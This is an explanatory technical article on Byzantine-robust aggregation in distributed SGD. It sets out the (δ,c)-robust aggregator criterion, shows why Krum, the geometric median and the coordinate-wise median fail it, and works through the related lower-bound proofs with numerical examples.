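# The (δ,c)-robust aggregator criterion in Byzantine-tolerant distributed SGD, and why Krum and the median rules fail it

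## Distributed training with malicious workers

Distributed stochastic gradient descent (distributed SGD) trains one machine-learning model on many computers at once. Each computer, or worker, calculates from its own data how the model should change. A central machine, the server, combines these proposals, usually by averaging them, and updates the model. Byzantine-tolerant versions of the method are meant to handle workers that send wrong or hostile proposals. The term "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper in which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease compared unreliable computers to generals of the Byzantine army, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan by messenger.

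The usual defence is to replace the average with a rule that limits how far a few bad inputs can move the result. Three such rules, Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median, entered the field between 2017 and 2019. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) showed that limiting the effect of bad inputs is not enough, because all three rules can fail even when every worker is honest. The paper proposed a stricter standard, the (δ,c)-robust aggregator criterion, which limits the distance between the rule's output and the average of what the honest workers sent.

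### Who the workers are

Inside a single data centre, one operator owns and monitors every machine. The problem is worse when the workers belong to other people, as in federated learning, which lets several devices or organisations train a shared model while the raw data stay where they are (European Data Protection Supervisor, *TechDispatch #1/2025*, 2025). *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) cites Google's tests of federated learning in its phone keyboard and warns that outsiders can easily reprogram such devices. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) gives the medical example of patient records that are held in many separate health systems and are hard to pool.

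Volunteers now also train language models together over the internet. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) describes a 40-day run in which 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters. Anyone could join, and there were 669 arrivals and 607 departures during the run. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes training a model of 72 billion parameters with participants who needed nobody's approval. Both projects still combine contributions by averaging, and place their safeguards outside the averaging step. Agora, for instance, verifies each newcomer's software before admitting it.

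### One round of training

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, which form a vector w. A loss function measures how badly the model does on given data. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. One round of distributed SGD with n workers goes as follows.

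1. The server sends the current parameters w to every worker.
2. Each worker draws a small random sample of its data, a mini-batch, and computes the gradient of the loss on that sample.
3. The workers send their gradients, x₁ to xₙ, to the server.
4. The server turns the n vectors into one with an aggregation rule A and takes a step: new w = w − η · A(x₁, …, xₙ), where η is a small positive number, the step size.

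In ordinary distributed SGD the rule A is the plain average. Then the next round begins.

Honest workers send different vectors for two reasons. One is sampling noise, since two workers with identical data still draw different mini-batches. We measure this noise by its variance, which depends on expectation and squared distance. The expectation E[X] of a random quantity X is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. The squared Euclidean distance ‖a − b‖² between two vectors is the sum of the squared differences of their coordinates, so for (1, 2) and (4, 6) it is 3² + 4² = 25. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) define the variance of a random vector as its expected squared distance from its expectation.

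The standard assumption is that a worker's mini-batch gradient has an expectation equal to the gradient over all of that worker's data, and a variance of at most σ². The purpose of averaging is to reduce this variance. If nine workers have the same data distribution and draw their samples independently, the average of their gradients has one ninth of the variance of a single gradient, while picking one worker's gradient at random does not reduce the variance.

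The other reason is that the workers' data differ. A children's hospital and a cancer clinic would compute different gradients even if each used every record it holds. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, treat sampling noise and differences in the data separately. The distinction matters because larger mini-batches and worker momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its past gradients, reduce only the sampling noise. Researchers commonly measure the difference in data by the squared distance from each honest worker's true gradient to the mean of all the honest ones, averaged over the honest workers, and assume that this average never exceeds some number G². Ruan and colleagues generalise this measure.

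### What a Byzantine worker may do

An honest worker follows the four steps above, while a Byzantine worker may send any vector. At most f of the n workers are Byzantine, so their fraction is at most δ = f/n.

The definition deliberately does not depend on motive. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, list crashed machines, buggy or hacked software, and corrupted or deliberately crafted data among the causes, and treat the Byzantine worker as the worst case that covers them all. A guarantee that holds for arbitrary vectors also covers those produced by accidental faults.

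To model the worst case, researchers also give the attacker nearly complete information. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, let the Byzantine workers coordinate and see the aggregation rule and all the other workers' vectors before choosing their own. Chen and colleagues also give the attacker all the training data and the random numbers that the server generates. The server therefore can't protect itself by averaging a random subset of workers each round, because the attacker can predict the subset and time its attack accordingly.

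The attacker cannot tamper with the server or with honest workers' messages. In Blanchard and colleagues' model, the server treats a missing message as a zero vector. Karimireddy and colleagues fix the set of Byzantine workers for the whole of training, while Chen and colleagues let it change from round to round. This difference does not matter for a rule that uses only the current round's vectors.

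The honest workers must be in the majority. If five of ten workers send numbers near 1 and the other five send numbers near 1,000, the server cannot tell from the numbers alone which group is honest.

### How one worker breaks the average

Take a model with a single parameter, so that each gradient is just a number. Nine honest workers send 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and so on up to 1.4. Their average, the honest average x̄, is exactly 1. A tenth worker sends −1,000. The server computes

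(9 − 1,000) / 10 = −99.1,

and takes a step about a hundred times too large, in the wrong direction.

The attacker can make the average equal any value u by having the tenth worker send 10u − 9. For u = −1, that worker sends −19, which reverses the correct step. Adding honest workers does not prevent this, because the attacker can send a larger number. Blanchard and colleagues proved that if the server combines the vectors with any fixed non-zero weights, one Byzantine worker can force the result to be any vector. A Byzantine-tolerant rule therefore has to be non-linear.

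One simple defense is to limit the size of each input. Covenant-72B, by Lidin and colleagues, rescales each contribution relative to the median length of all the contributions, so that no participant can dominate through size alone. In the example above, cutting −1,000 down to about −1 would bring the average from −99.1 back to roughly 0.8, which might be good enough for many purposes. But the attacker still chooses the direction of a full-sized vector, and Yin and colleagues warn that even moderate values from a few machines, which are hard to detect, can reduce performance considerably.

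### Why the server cannot just throw the culprits out

Suppose nine workers send 1 and the tenth sends 6. The server cannot tell from these numbers alone whether the tenth is Byzantine, in which case the honest average is 1, or an honest hospital with unusual patients, in which case it is 1.5. If the hospital is honest, discarding the 6 would remove from the model the patients least represented in the other nine workers' data.

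Gaucher and colleagues point out that nothing distinguishes a Byzantine worker from an honest one whose data are far from everyone else's. Any guarantee therefore has to assume some limit on how far apart honest vectors can be. *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2025) avoids removing suspects because removal may affect accuracy when the data differ and no worker is malicious.

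Organisers sometimes have extra information that would help. In Covenant-72B, a validator tests whether contributions lower the loss on small batches of text and uses the scores to decide which ones enter the average. This works because the organisers hold the training text. Ruan and colleagues note that in federated learning the server often has no clean data to test against. It may not even see the individual vectors. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that protects device owners' privacy by revealing only a combined result to the server. This requires a milder threat model, in which corrupted devices may submit any update but must follow the protocol that combines them.

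Most research on aggregation rules excludes such extras. The server must produce one vector using only the n vectors it receives and possibly the number f.

### Three rules that resist outliers

The rules at issue here all look, in one sense or another, for the middle of the inputs.

- **Krum**, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, returns the single input closest to its nearest neighbours.
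- **The geometric median**, which Chen and colleagues brought into Byzantine-tolerant training in 2017 and Pillutla and colleagues adapted to federated learning in 2019 under the name RFA, is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all inputs.
- **The coordinate-wise median**, which Yin and colleagues analysed for this purpose in 2018, is the vector made of the ordinary median of each coordinate.

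All three rules do well on the ten numbers from the example of the broken average, 0.6 to 1.4 and −1,000. The ordinary median is 0.95, halfway between the two middle values. For single numbers, the geometric median is also a median, but any point from 0.9 to 1.0 is equally valid. Krum returns 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1, whose scores tie. Replacing −1,000 with −1,000,000 would change none of these results.

### Bounded output and accurate output

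Classical robust statistics was mainly concerned with that last property. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, statisticians looked for estimators that a large fraction of corrupted inputs could not push to infinity. The largest fraction an estimator can withstand is its breakdown point. The geometric median is about as good as possible by this standard, because corrupted points cannot push it to infinity as long as they make up less than half of the total.

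Bounded output, though, is a weak requirement for training a model. In an extreme case given by Yin and colleagues, a server that ignores its workers and always outputs zero is immune to Byzantine workers, but the model doesn't learn anything.

A median can make the same kind of error even without an attacker. Suppose that, of nine honest workers, six draw examples the model already handles well and send a gradient of 0, while three draw hard examples and send 3. The honest average is 1. If a malicious tenth worker joins, the median of the ten values is 0 whatever that worker sends. The model therefore does not move, although averaging the honest gradients would give a step of size 1. Without the tenth worker, the median would still be 0, while the plain average would be exactly right.

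One such round would do little harm, but training repeats the aggregation thousands of times. Covenant-72B, for example, passed 110,000 local steps at 30 steps per round, or more than 3,600 rounds. If the hard examples are always in the minority, the median leaves them out in every round.

Researchers gradually moved from counting how many adversaries a rule tolerates to measuring how far its output lies from the honest average, as Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) describe in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. An intermediate step was the 2017 condition of Blanchard and colleagues, which requires the output to point, on average, in roughly the direction of the true gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues treat the honest average x̄ as the ideal and judge a rule by the expected squared distance of its output x̂ from x̄, E‖x̂ − x̄‖². In the example with six zeros and three threes, the median's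 squared error is 1 whether or not there is an attacker.

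## The (δ,c)-robust aggregator criterion

A squared error of 1 means little unless we know how far apart the honest vectors are. If someone multiplied the loss function by ten, the workers in the last example would send 0 and 30 instead of 0 and 3. The median's squared error would rise from 1 to 100, although the rule would be working as well as before. A standard for aggregation rules therefore has to measure the error relative to the spread of the honest vectors. It should also depend on the share of attackers, because a server with one Byzantine worker in a thousand ought to do better than one with three in ten. Karimireddy and colleagues combine both requirements in one inequality, Definition C of their 2021 paper.

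### Definition C

Suppose a server receives n random vectors x₁, …, xₙ. At least (1 − δ)n of them come from honest workers, where δ is no larger than some limit δmax, itself at most one half. The honest vectors are independent, and for every fixed pair of honest workers i and j,

E‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² ≤ ρ².

The remaining vectors may be anything. An aggregation rule is a (δmax,c)-robust aggregator if its output x̂ satisfies

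E‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≤ cδρ²,

where x̄ is the honest average. Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022), in *Variance Reduction Is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, shortened the name to (δ,c)-robust aggregator, and later papers have followed them.

Taking the square root of the bound shows that the typical distance between the output and the honest average is at most √(cδ) times ρ. With c = 1, that is a tenth of ρ if one worker in a hundred is Byzantine, and a fifth of ρ if four in a hundred are.

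The bound ρ² limits the expected squared distance between any two honest workers' gradients, so the gradients need not have the same expectation. If two workers have the same data distribution and each gradient has variance σ², this expected squared distance is 2σ², because both gradients contribute noise. If their data distributions differ, ρ² must also cover the squared distance between their true gradients.

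The pair is "fixed" because we choose it before any worker draws a mini-batch, instead of picking the two most distant vectors afterwards. Among 1,000 independent draws from a standard normal distribution, any fixed pair has an expected squared distance of 2, but the smallest and largest draws are typically about 6.5 apart, a squared distance of over 40. A bound on the most distant pair would grow with the number of workers even if each worker's noise stayed the same.

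The target is x̄, which is itself a noisy estimate of the true gradient. If there is at least one Byzantine worker, measuring the distance to the true gradient instead changes only the constant. In that case δ is at least 1/n, and Karimireddy and colleagues show that for identically distributed honest vectors the noise in x̄ contributes at most 2δρ². With no Byzantine workers, the choice matters because the plain average equals x̄ exactly but still misses the true gradient by some sampling error.

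The expectation on the left covers the honest workers' sampling and any randomness in the rule. The inequality has to hold whatever the Byzantine workers send, but it still allows an occasional very bad output. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, show this by adding independent Gaussian noise with variance cδρ² to the output of any rule that meets the criterion with constant c. The new rule meets the criterion with constant 2c, but its output is unbounded. The criterion therefore does not imply the older requirement of bounded output, so they assume boundedness separately. They regard this assumption as a formality, since the popular rules that meet the criterion also satisfy it.

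In the original name, δmax is the breakdown point, the largest Byzantine fraction for which the guarantee holds, and c determines how good the output is below that point. A good rule has a large δmax and a small c.

### The two cases with no error

If δ = 0, every worker is honest, so x̄ is the average of all the inputs. The right-hand side is zero, so the rule must return exactly this average.

If ρ = 0, the right-hand side is zero. The honest workers, who form a majority, then all send the same vector, and the rule must return it. The plain average fails this requirement with even one attacker. A median meets it but fails when δ = 0, as in the example with six zeros and three threes. A rule that meets the criterion must therefore return the average when there are no attackers and the majority's vector when the honest workers all agree.

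An aggregator could easily meet the criterion at δ = 0 alone, because the server knows δ and could take the plain average when δ = 0 and a median otherwise. The criterion is harder to meet when δ is small but positive, as when one worker in a hundred or one in a thousand is an attacker. For these values, Karimireddy and colleagues ask that the error degrade "gracefully with δ", meaning in proportion to it.

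### Why c must not depend on δ or n

The criterion is meaningful only if the same constant c works for all n and all δ up to δmax. If c could be 3/δ, the bound cδρ² would become 3ρ², whether attackers made up 0.1% or 30% of the workers. This bound is very weak, because a server that could identify one honest worker and copy its vector would have an expected squared error of at most ρ².

Letting c grow with n creates the same problem. If at least one worker is Byzantine, δ is at least 1/n, so setting c = 3n again gives a bound of at least 3ρ².

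With c fixed, the guarantee improves as attackers become rarer. If the number of Byzantine workers stays at one while n grows from 100 to 10,000, the permitted squared error falls by a factor of 100. Adding workers does not lower the bound if the Byzantine fraction stays the same. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a squared error below a constant times δρ².

### What the server may know

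Definition C leaves open whether the server can use ρ when it computes its output. This matters in practice because ρ changes during training, while the fraction of Byzantine workers stays the same. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, therefore introduced an "agnostic" form of the criterion. (The paper first appeared in 2020, but the version with this definition builds on the 2021 paper.) The inequality is unchanged, but the server may use only δ and not ρ, so the same rule has to work for every value of ρ.

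This excludes, for example, a server that shortens every vector longer than 2 to length 2 and then averages. If nine honest workers send 0 and a Byzantine worker sends 1, no vector exceeds the limit, so the server returns 0.1. But ρ is zero here, so the permitted error is also zero. A server given ρ = 0 could have set its limit to 0 and returned the right answer. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) uses a similar example to show that centered clipping, which limits each vector's distance from a running estimate, has no finite robustness coefficient if the limit is fixed in advance.

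The server does not need to know the exact fraction of Byzantine workers, only an upper bound δ on it. Malinovsky and colleagues require only that the real fraction be no larger than δ and that δ be no larger than δmax. An operator can therefore allow for 20 attackers among 100 workers even if there is only one, but the guarantee is then the one for δ = 0.2.

### Averaging over pairs

Gorbunov and colleagues relax the assumptions about the honest vectors. They require the bound E‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² ≤ ρ² to hold only on average over all pairs of different honest workers, rather than for every pair, and they don't require independence. A rule that satisfies their criterion also satisfies the original with the same c, because if every pair satisfies the bound, so does the average.

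They describe the original assumption as only "marginally stronger". This is right when the honest workers' data are similar, but one unusual worker can make ρ² much larger in the original form than in the averaged one. Suppose that 99 honest workers send 0 and one sends 10. The original form uses the largest squared distance between any pair, so ρ² = 100. The averaged form gives ρ² = 2, because only 99 of the 4,950 pairs include the unusual worker. It therefore permits 50 times less error.

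Papers that work with c now generally use this form. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (August 2026) adopts it unchanged.

### The version without probability

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, removed chance from the criterion altogether. For a set S of n − f workers, let x̄ be the average of their vectors and let V be their empirical variance, the mean squared distance from x̄:

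V = (1/|S|) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖², summed over the workers i in S.

A rule is (f,κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and for every such set S,

‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≤ κV.

The criterion covers "every such set" because the server does not know which workers are honest. Any n − f workers might be the honest ones, so a single output has to be close to the average of every group of that size. With 100 workers, of whom 10 may be Byzantine, there are more than 17 trillion such groups.

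If a rule satisfies this definition for some κ, it also satisfies it for every larger κ. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define a rule's robustness coefficient as the smallest valid κ, which is the largest ratio of squared error to V that any inputs and any choice of S can produce. One can then compare rules directly by their coefficients. Allouah and colleagues prove that κ is at least f/(n − 2f), so the coefficient is positive whenever f is at least 1.

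Recent work on convergence mostly starts from this form. Ruan and colleagues use it, with b in place of f, and so do Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2025) in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*. One weakness is that V adds up the variance of every coordinate, which can be very large in a model with billions of parameters. Gaucher and colleagues propose a finer version that replaces V with a norm of the covariance matrix, such as the largest variance in any single direction. They find that this can improve the guarantee by a factor of up to √d, where d is the number of parameters, when the noise is about equally strong in all directions.

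### Converting κ into c

The deterministic form measures distances from the average and Definition C measures distances between pairs, but the two are closely related. Let S have m members and write yᵢ = xᵢ − x̄ for each worker's deviation. For any two workers,

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = ‖yᵢ‖² + ‖yⱼ‖² − 2yᵢ·yⱼ,

where yᵢ·yⱼ is the dot product. Now average over all m² ordered pairs, including those that match a worker with itself. The first two terms each average to V. The dot products average to zero, because the deviations from an average add up to zero. So the mean squared distance between pairs is exactly 2V.

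For an (f,κ)-robust rule it follows that the squared error is at most κV, or κ/2 times the mean squared distance between pairs. This holds for every possible draw of the vectors, so it also holds after taking expectations, and the expected squared distance between any pair is at most ρ². Hence

E‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≤ (κ/2)ρ².

Comparing this with cδρ² gives κ = 2cδ, or c = κn/(2f). A rule meets the criterion with a constant c if its κ is proportional to f/n. A rule with κ = 4f/n has c = 2 for any number of Byzantine workers. If κ instead stays at 0.4, then c is 2 when 10% of workers are Byzantine, 20 when 1% are, and 200 when 0.1% are.

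Many rules have a κ proportional to f/(n − 2f) instead, which is δ/(1 − 2δ). Allouah and colleagues show that this is also enough, provided δmax is strictly below one half. If κ = f/(n − 2f), then c = 1/(2(1 − 2δ)), which is about 0.5 for small δ, 2.5 at δ = 0.4 and 25 at δ = 0.49. No finite c covers the whole range up to one half, so δmax and c have to be chosen together. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values of each coordinate and averages the rest, has a κ of this form and so meets the criterion.

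The conversion also works in reverse for Gorbunov and colleagues' version. Their average leaves out pairs of a worker with itself, which makes it slightly larger, 2V · m/(m − 1). Their definition doesn't require the vectors to be independent or even random, so we can apply its inequality to n fixed vectors. For a rule that uses neither random numbers nor ρ, this gives the (f,κ) inequality with κ = 2cδ · m/(m − 1). With 90 honest workers, the last factor is 1.01. The averaged and deterministic criteria are therefore practically the same for such rules.

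The coefficient κ can also be used to measure the harm of overestimating the number of Byzantine workers. Suppose the server sets its rule to withstand f̂ Byzantine workers when there are only f. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that κ for the actual number f is then at least f̂/(n − f − f̂). With 100 workers, one attacker and a rule set for 20, this lower bound is 20/79, or about 0.25. If the rule had been set for one attacker, the bound would have been 1/98, about 25 times smaller.

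### An example that catches all three rules

A simple example from Karimireddy and colleagues shows that Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median fail the criterion. In the example, n is odd, every worker is honest, and each independently sends +1 or −1 with equal probability.

Two workers agree half the time, in which case their squared distance is 0, and disagree half the time, in which case it is 4. So ρ² = 2. The honest average x̄ is close to 0 when n is large. But none of the three rules can return anything close to 0. Krum always returns one of its inputs, and both medians return whichever of +1 and −1 more workers sent. Each rule is thus off by about 1, and the criterion requires 1 ≤ c · δ · 2, or

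c ≥ 1/(2δ), approximately.

No constant satisfies this for all δ, because 1/(2δ) grows without limit as δ shrinks.

A rule that returns +1 or −1 has a squared error of at least (1 − |x̄|)², even if it always picks the better sign. The expected value of this bound is 1 − 2E|x̄| + 1/n. The table gives this value for a server that allows for one Byzantine worker, so δ = 1/n.

| Workers n | Expected squared error, at least | Required c, at least |
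|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.60 | 3.3 |
| 101 | 0.85 | 43 |
| 1,001 | 0.95 | 476 |
| 10,001 | 0.98 | 4,921 |

The error rises slightly with the number of workers, because x̄ gets closer to 0 while the output stays at ±1. A plain average would have no error in any row. The results are the same if the workers send vectors instead of single numbers, with ±1 in the first coordinate and 0 in all the others.

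The definition requires *at least* (1 − δ)n honest workers, so it still applies when the server allows for an attacker but all the workers are honest, which is the case operators usually hope for.

The two values could come from sampling noise, for instance if each worker computes its gradient on a single training example and there are two kinds of example. Larger mini-batches would then help. The same setup appears in Karimireddy and colleagues' bucketing paper with fixed values. Odd-numbered workers hold −1 and even-numbered workers hold +1 because their data differ. Larger mini-batches have no effect in that case, and the three rules still return +1 or −1 in every round.

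### The same example without chance

A version with fixed inputs gives a lower bound on κ. Bareilles and colleagues use it for Krum, but it also works for the two medians. Suppose n is even, n/2 − 1 workers send 1, and the other n/2 + 1 send 0. Both medians return 0 because most of the inputs are 0. Krum also returns 0, because each 0 has more identical neighbours than each 1.

Now suppose that f of the workers who sent 0 are Byzantine. Among the n − f honest workers, the share who sent 1 is

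p = (n − 2) / (2(n − f)).

The honest average is p, and the variance of a set of zeros and ones with average p is p(1 − p). The output is 0, so the squared error is p². The ratio of squared error to variance is therefore p/(1 − p), which gives

κ ≥ (n − 2) / (n − 2f + 2).

For n = 100 and f = 1, this is 0.98. The 99 honest workers are split 49 to 50, their average is about 0.495, and the rule returns 0. The general lower limit f/(n − 2f) is 1/98 here, so the value for the three rules is at least 96 times the limit. The corresponding c = κn/(2f) is 49, close to the 1/(2δ) = 50 in the random example.

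With one Byzantine worker, the rule would have returned 0 without any interference, because a majority of the honest workers already sent 0. With f = 20, the attackers decide the outcome. The 80 honest workers are split 49 to 31 in favour of 1, and the 20 Byzantine zeros turn that into a majority for 0. The bound rises to 98/62, about 1.58.

Allouah and colleagues had earlier used a similar arrangement, with the honest workers split as evenly as possible between −1 and +1 and the Byzantine workers all sending +1. They concluded that κ is at least 1/3 for all three rules whenever f is at least 1. This bound does not fall as n grows, but the criterion requires κ to shrink in proportion to f/n.

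### What it means to fail

Published papers appear to disagree on whether Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median satisfy the (δ,c) definition. Gorbunov and colleagues write that they do not, and Malinovsky and colleagues repeat this. But Allouah and colleagues prove that all three rules are (f,κ)-robust, and that (f,κ)-robustness implies the (δ,c) condition with c = κn/(2f). Taken literally, these results would mean that the three rules satisfy both definitions.

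The difference is whether c may change with δ. For any fixed n and f with 0 < f < n/2, the inequality holds with c = κn/(2f), which is finite. Allouah and colleagues remark that the bucketing paper never formally requires c to stay constant. Without that requirement, the definition would exclude hardly anything. The three rules fail when c must be constant, because the c they need grows as δ shrinks.

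A rule can therefore fail the criterion even if its error stays below a fixed multiple of ρ² as long as δ stays clear of one half. It fails because the error does not shrink as attackers become rarer. For example, Allouah and colleagues' upper bound for the geometric median translates into a c of about 18 at δ = 0.2, about 204 at δ = 0.01 and about 2,000 at δ = 0.001.

For an operator who expects a fifth of the workers to be malicious, how large c has to be matters more than whether a rule passes, since all of these rules satisfy the inequality at a fixed δ of 0.2. With 20 Byzantine workers in a hundred, the lower bound of 1.58 for the three rules is less than five times the general limit of 1/3. With one in a hundred, it is 96 times the limit. Krum and the medians do worst on this criterion when there are almost no attackers, which is also when the plain average they replace would be nearly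 or exactly right.

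## Why no rule can do better than a constant times δρ²

The criterion permits an error of cδρ², which does not shrink as workers join. Karimireddy and colleagues prove in Theorem III of their 2021 paper that no rule can avoid an error of this order. They describe two situations in which the server receives the same data but should return different answers, so any output is wrong in at least one of them. They adapted the argument from robust statistics, citing *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016).

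### Two worlds that produce the same data

Take a model with one parameter, so that each gradient is a number, and let δn be a whole number.

In the all-honest world, each worker independently sends the large value ρ/√δ with probability δ/2, and 0 otherwise. This could happen if a rare kind of training example had a very large gradient.

In the attacked world, the honest workers all send 0. To imitate the rare examples, the Byzantine workers, at most δn of them, draw a random number B with the same distribution as the count of large values in the all-honest world, and B of them send ρ/√δ. If B is larger than δn, only δn of them can do so.

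Both worlds have to satisfy the assumptions of Definition C. In the all-honest world, two workers send different values with probability 2 · (δ/2) · (1 − δ/2), and the squared distance is then ρ²/δ. The expected squared distance is therefore

δ(1 − δ/2) · ρ²/δ = ρ²(1 − δ/2),

which is below ρ², as required. In the attacked world, the honest workers agree exactly, so the condition holds trivially. Since the same δ and ρ are valid in both worlds, telling the server these numbers does not help it. Neither does unlimited computing power.

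The expected value of B is n · δ/2. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds twice its expected value with probability at most one half, so B is at most δn with probability at least one half. When B ≤ δn, the attackers have enough workers to reproduce the data of the all-honest world exactly.

The right answers still differ. The expected value of an honest gradient, the population mean μ, is 0 in the attacked world, while in the all-honest world it is

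(δ/2) · ρ/√δ = ρ√δ/2.

The squared gap between the two targets is δρ²/4. It does not depend on the number of workers, so adding workers at the same Byzantine fraction does not reduce it.

### From the gap to an error

Karimireddy and colleagues stop here and conclude that any output must have an error of the order of the gap. To get an explicit constant, suppose the data coincide and the server returns t. Its squared error is t² in the attacked world and (t − μ)² in the all-honest world, where μ = ρ√δ/2. The sum of the two is smallest when t is halfway between the targets, where it equals μ²/2 = δρ²/8. Since the data coincide at least half the time, the expected squared errors in the two worlds add up to at least δρ²/16, so at least one of them is at least δρ²/32.

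The data match worker by worker only if the Byzantine workers are the ones who would have drawn the large value, so the Byzantine set in the attacked world must be random. In Definition C, the set is fixed. But if the expected error averaged over all possible sets is at least δρ²/32, it is at least that for some particular set, and the attacker can use that one.

With n = 100, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the large value is about 3.16 and each honest worker sends it with probability 0.05. The server typically receives 95 zeros and five values of 3.16. The target is 0.158 if everyone is honest and 0 if the five are Byzantine, so the squared gap is 0.025. The best compromise is the midpoint, 0.079, which has a squared error of about 0.006 in either case. The general bound δρ²/32 gives only 0.003 because it relies on Markov's inequality, which guarantees only that the number of large values is ten or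 below at least half the time. In this example, that happens about 99% of the time.

### What the printed theorem claims

In the published version, Theorem III gives a lower bound of δρ² on the error, but its proof supports only a constant fraction of that, such as the 1/32 above. This does not affect the criterion, which leaves c open, but it means the proof does not show that c must be at least 1.

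The lower bound has a better constant if the server does not know ρ. In the attacked world the honest vectors are identical, so their spread is zero. The agnostic form of the criterion therefore permits no error, and the rule must return exactly 0. It then also returns 0 in the all-honest world whenever it receives the same data as in the attacked world, so its expected squared error in the all-honest world is at least δρ²/8.

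The theorem also uses the distance to μ, while Definition C uses the distance to x̄. In the all-honest world, x̄ has expectation μ and variance ρ²(1 − δ/2)/(2n). This variance is less than 2/(δn) times the squared gap of δρ²/4. It is 19% of the squared gap for δn = 10 and about 0.2% for δn = 1,000. When δn is large, x̄ is therefore nearly always close to μ, and the proof works almost unchanged.

When only one of many workers is Byzantine (δn = 1), about 61% of the time no worker in the all-honest world sends the large value, so x̄ is 0 and both worlds have the same right answer. But about 30% of the time exactly one worker sends it, and x̄ is ρ/√n. Its squared distance from 0, the right answer in the other world, is then ρ²/n = δρ², and the rule's squared errors in the two worlds add up to at least δρ²/2. So one world has an expected squared error of at least about δρ²/13, which is still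 a constant times δρ².

### Why half the workers is too many

If δ reaches one half, the server cannot tell which half of the workers is honest. Suppose one half sends a and the other sends b. Whichever half is honest, its workers all agree, so ρ = 0 and the criterion requires the rule to return their value exactly. But the rule receives the same inputs in both cases and returns the same output, so its squared error is at least (a − b)²/4 in one of them. The attackers can send a value as far from the honest one as they like, so no finite c is enough, even if the server is given that ρ = 0.

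### The same limit without probability

Allouah and colleagues prove their lower bound on κ, f/(n − 2f), using an example in which n − f workers send 0 and the other f send 1.

First suppose the workers who sent 0 are the honest ones. Their variance is zero, so an (f,κ)-robust rule must return exactly their average, which is 0, for any κ.

Now keep the data and change the labels. Suppose the f workers who sent 1 are honest, along with n − 2f of those who sent 0. The rule sees the same input and still returns 0, but the honest average is now f/(n − f). The squared error is f²/(n − f)², and the variance of the honest values is

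V = f(n − 2f)/(n − f)².

Dividing one by the other gives κ ≥ f/(n − 2f). The condition n > 2f is also necessary, because if f were at least n/2, the second honest group could consist entirely of ones, and the rule would have to return both 0 and 1. Bareilles and colleagues note that similar limits appear in various forms in older work on robust statistics.

For n = 100 and f = 10, the honest average in the second case is 0.111 and the lower bound on κ is 10/80 = 0.125. This corresponds to c = 0.625, twenty times the 1/32 from the two-world argument. The deterministic version is stricter because the server cannot split the error between the two cases. When n − f workers agree exactly, the output must be 0, so all of the error occurs in the other case. The lower bound on κ also grows without limit as f approaches n/2, while the factor 1/32 stays the same. Some rules come within a constant factor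 of this lower bound, so no much higher one can hold for all rules.

### The cost of assuming too many attackers

An operator rarely knows f and has to set the rule for some guess f̂. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* extends the zeros-and-ones proof to this situation. Let n − f̂ workers send 0 and f̂ send 1. A rule built to withstand f̂ attackers must return 0, because the zeros might be all the honest values there are. If only f workers are really Byzantine, all f̂ ones may be honest. The honest average is then f̂/(n − f), and the same division as before gives

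κ ≥ f̂/(n − f − f̂).

The numerator contains the guess f̂ instead of the true number of attackers, so the bound stays positive even when there are none. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* also constructs a rule whose κ is at most 84 times the lower bound, so the dependence on f̂ is correct up to a constant factor, though 84 is large.

Underestimating the number of attackers is worse than overestimating it. If the coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops f̂ values at each end, but f > f̂ attackers send 1 and every honest worker sends 0, some 1s remain after trimming and the output is positive. The honest variance is zero, so the error exceeds κ times the variance for every finite κ.

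The same paper includes an experiment with this rule. Sixteen workers trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. In some runs no workers were Byzantine, and in others four were Byzantine and sent random noise. The table gives the accuracy in per cent when the data were distributed very unevenly among the workers and when they were distributed almost evenly.

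| Rule set for f̂ = | No attackers, uneven data | No attackers, even data | Four attackers, uneven data | Four attackers, even data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

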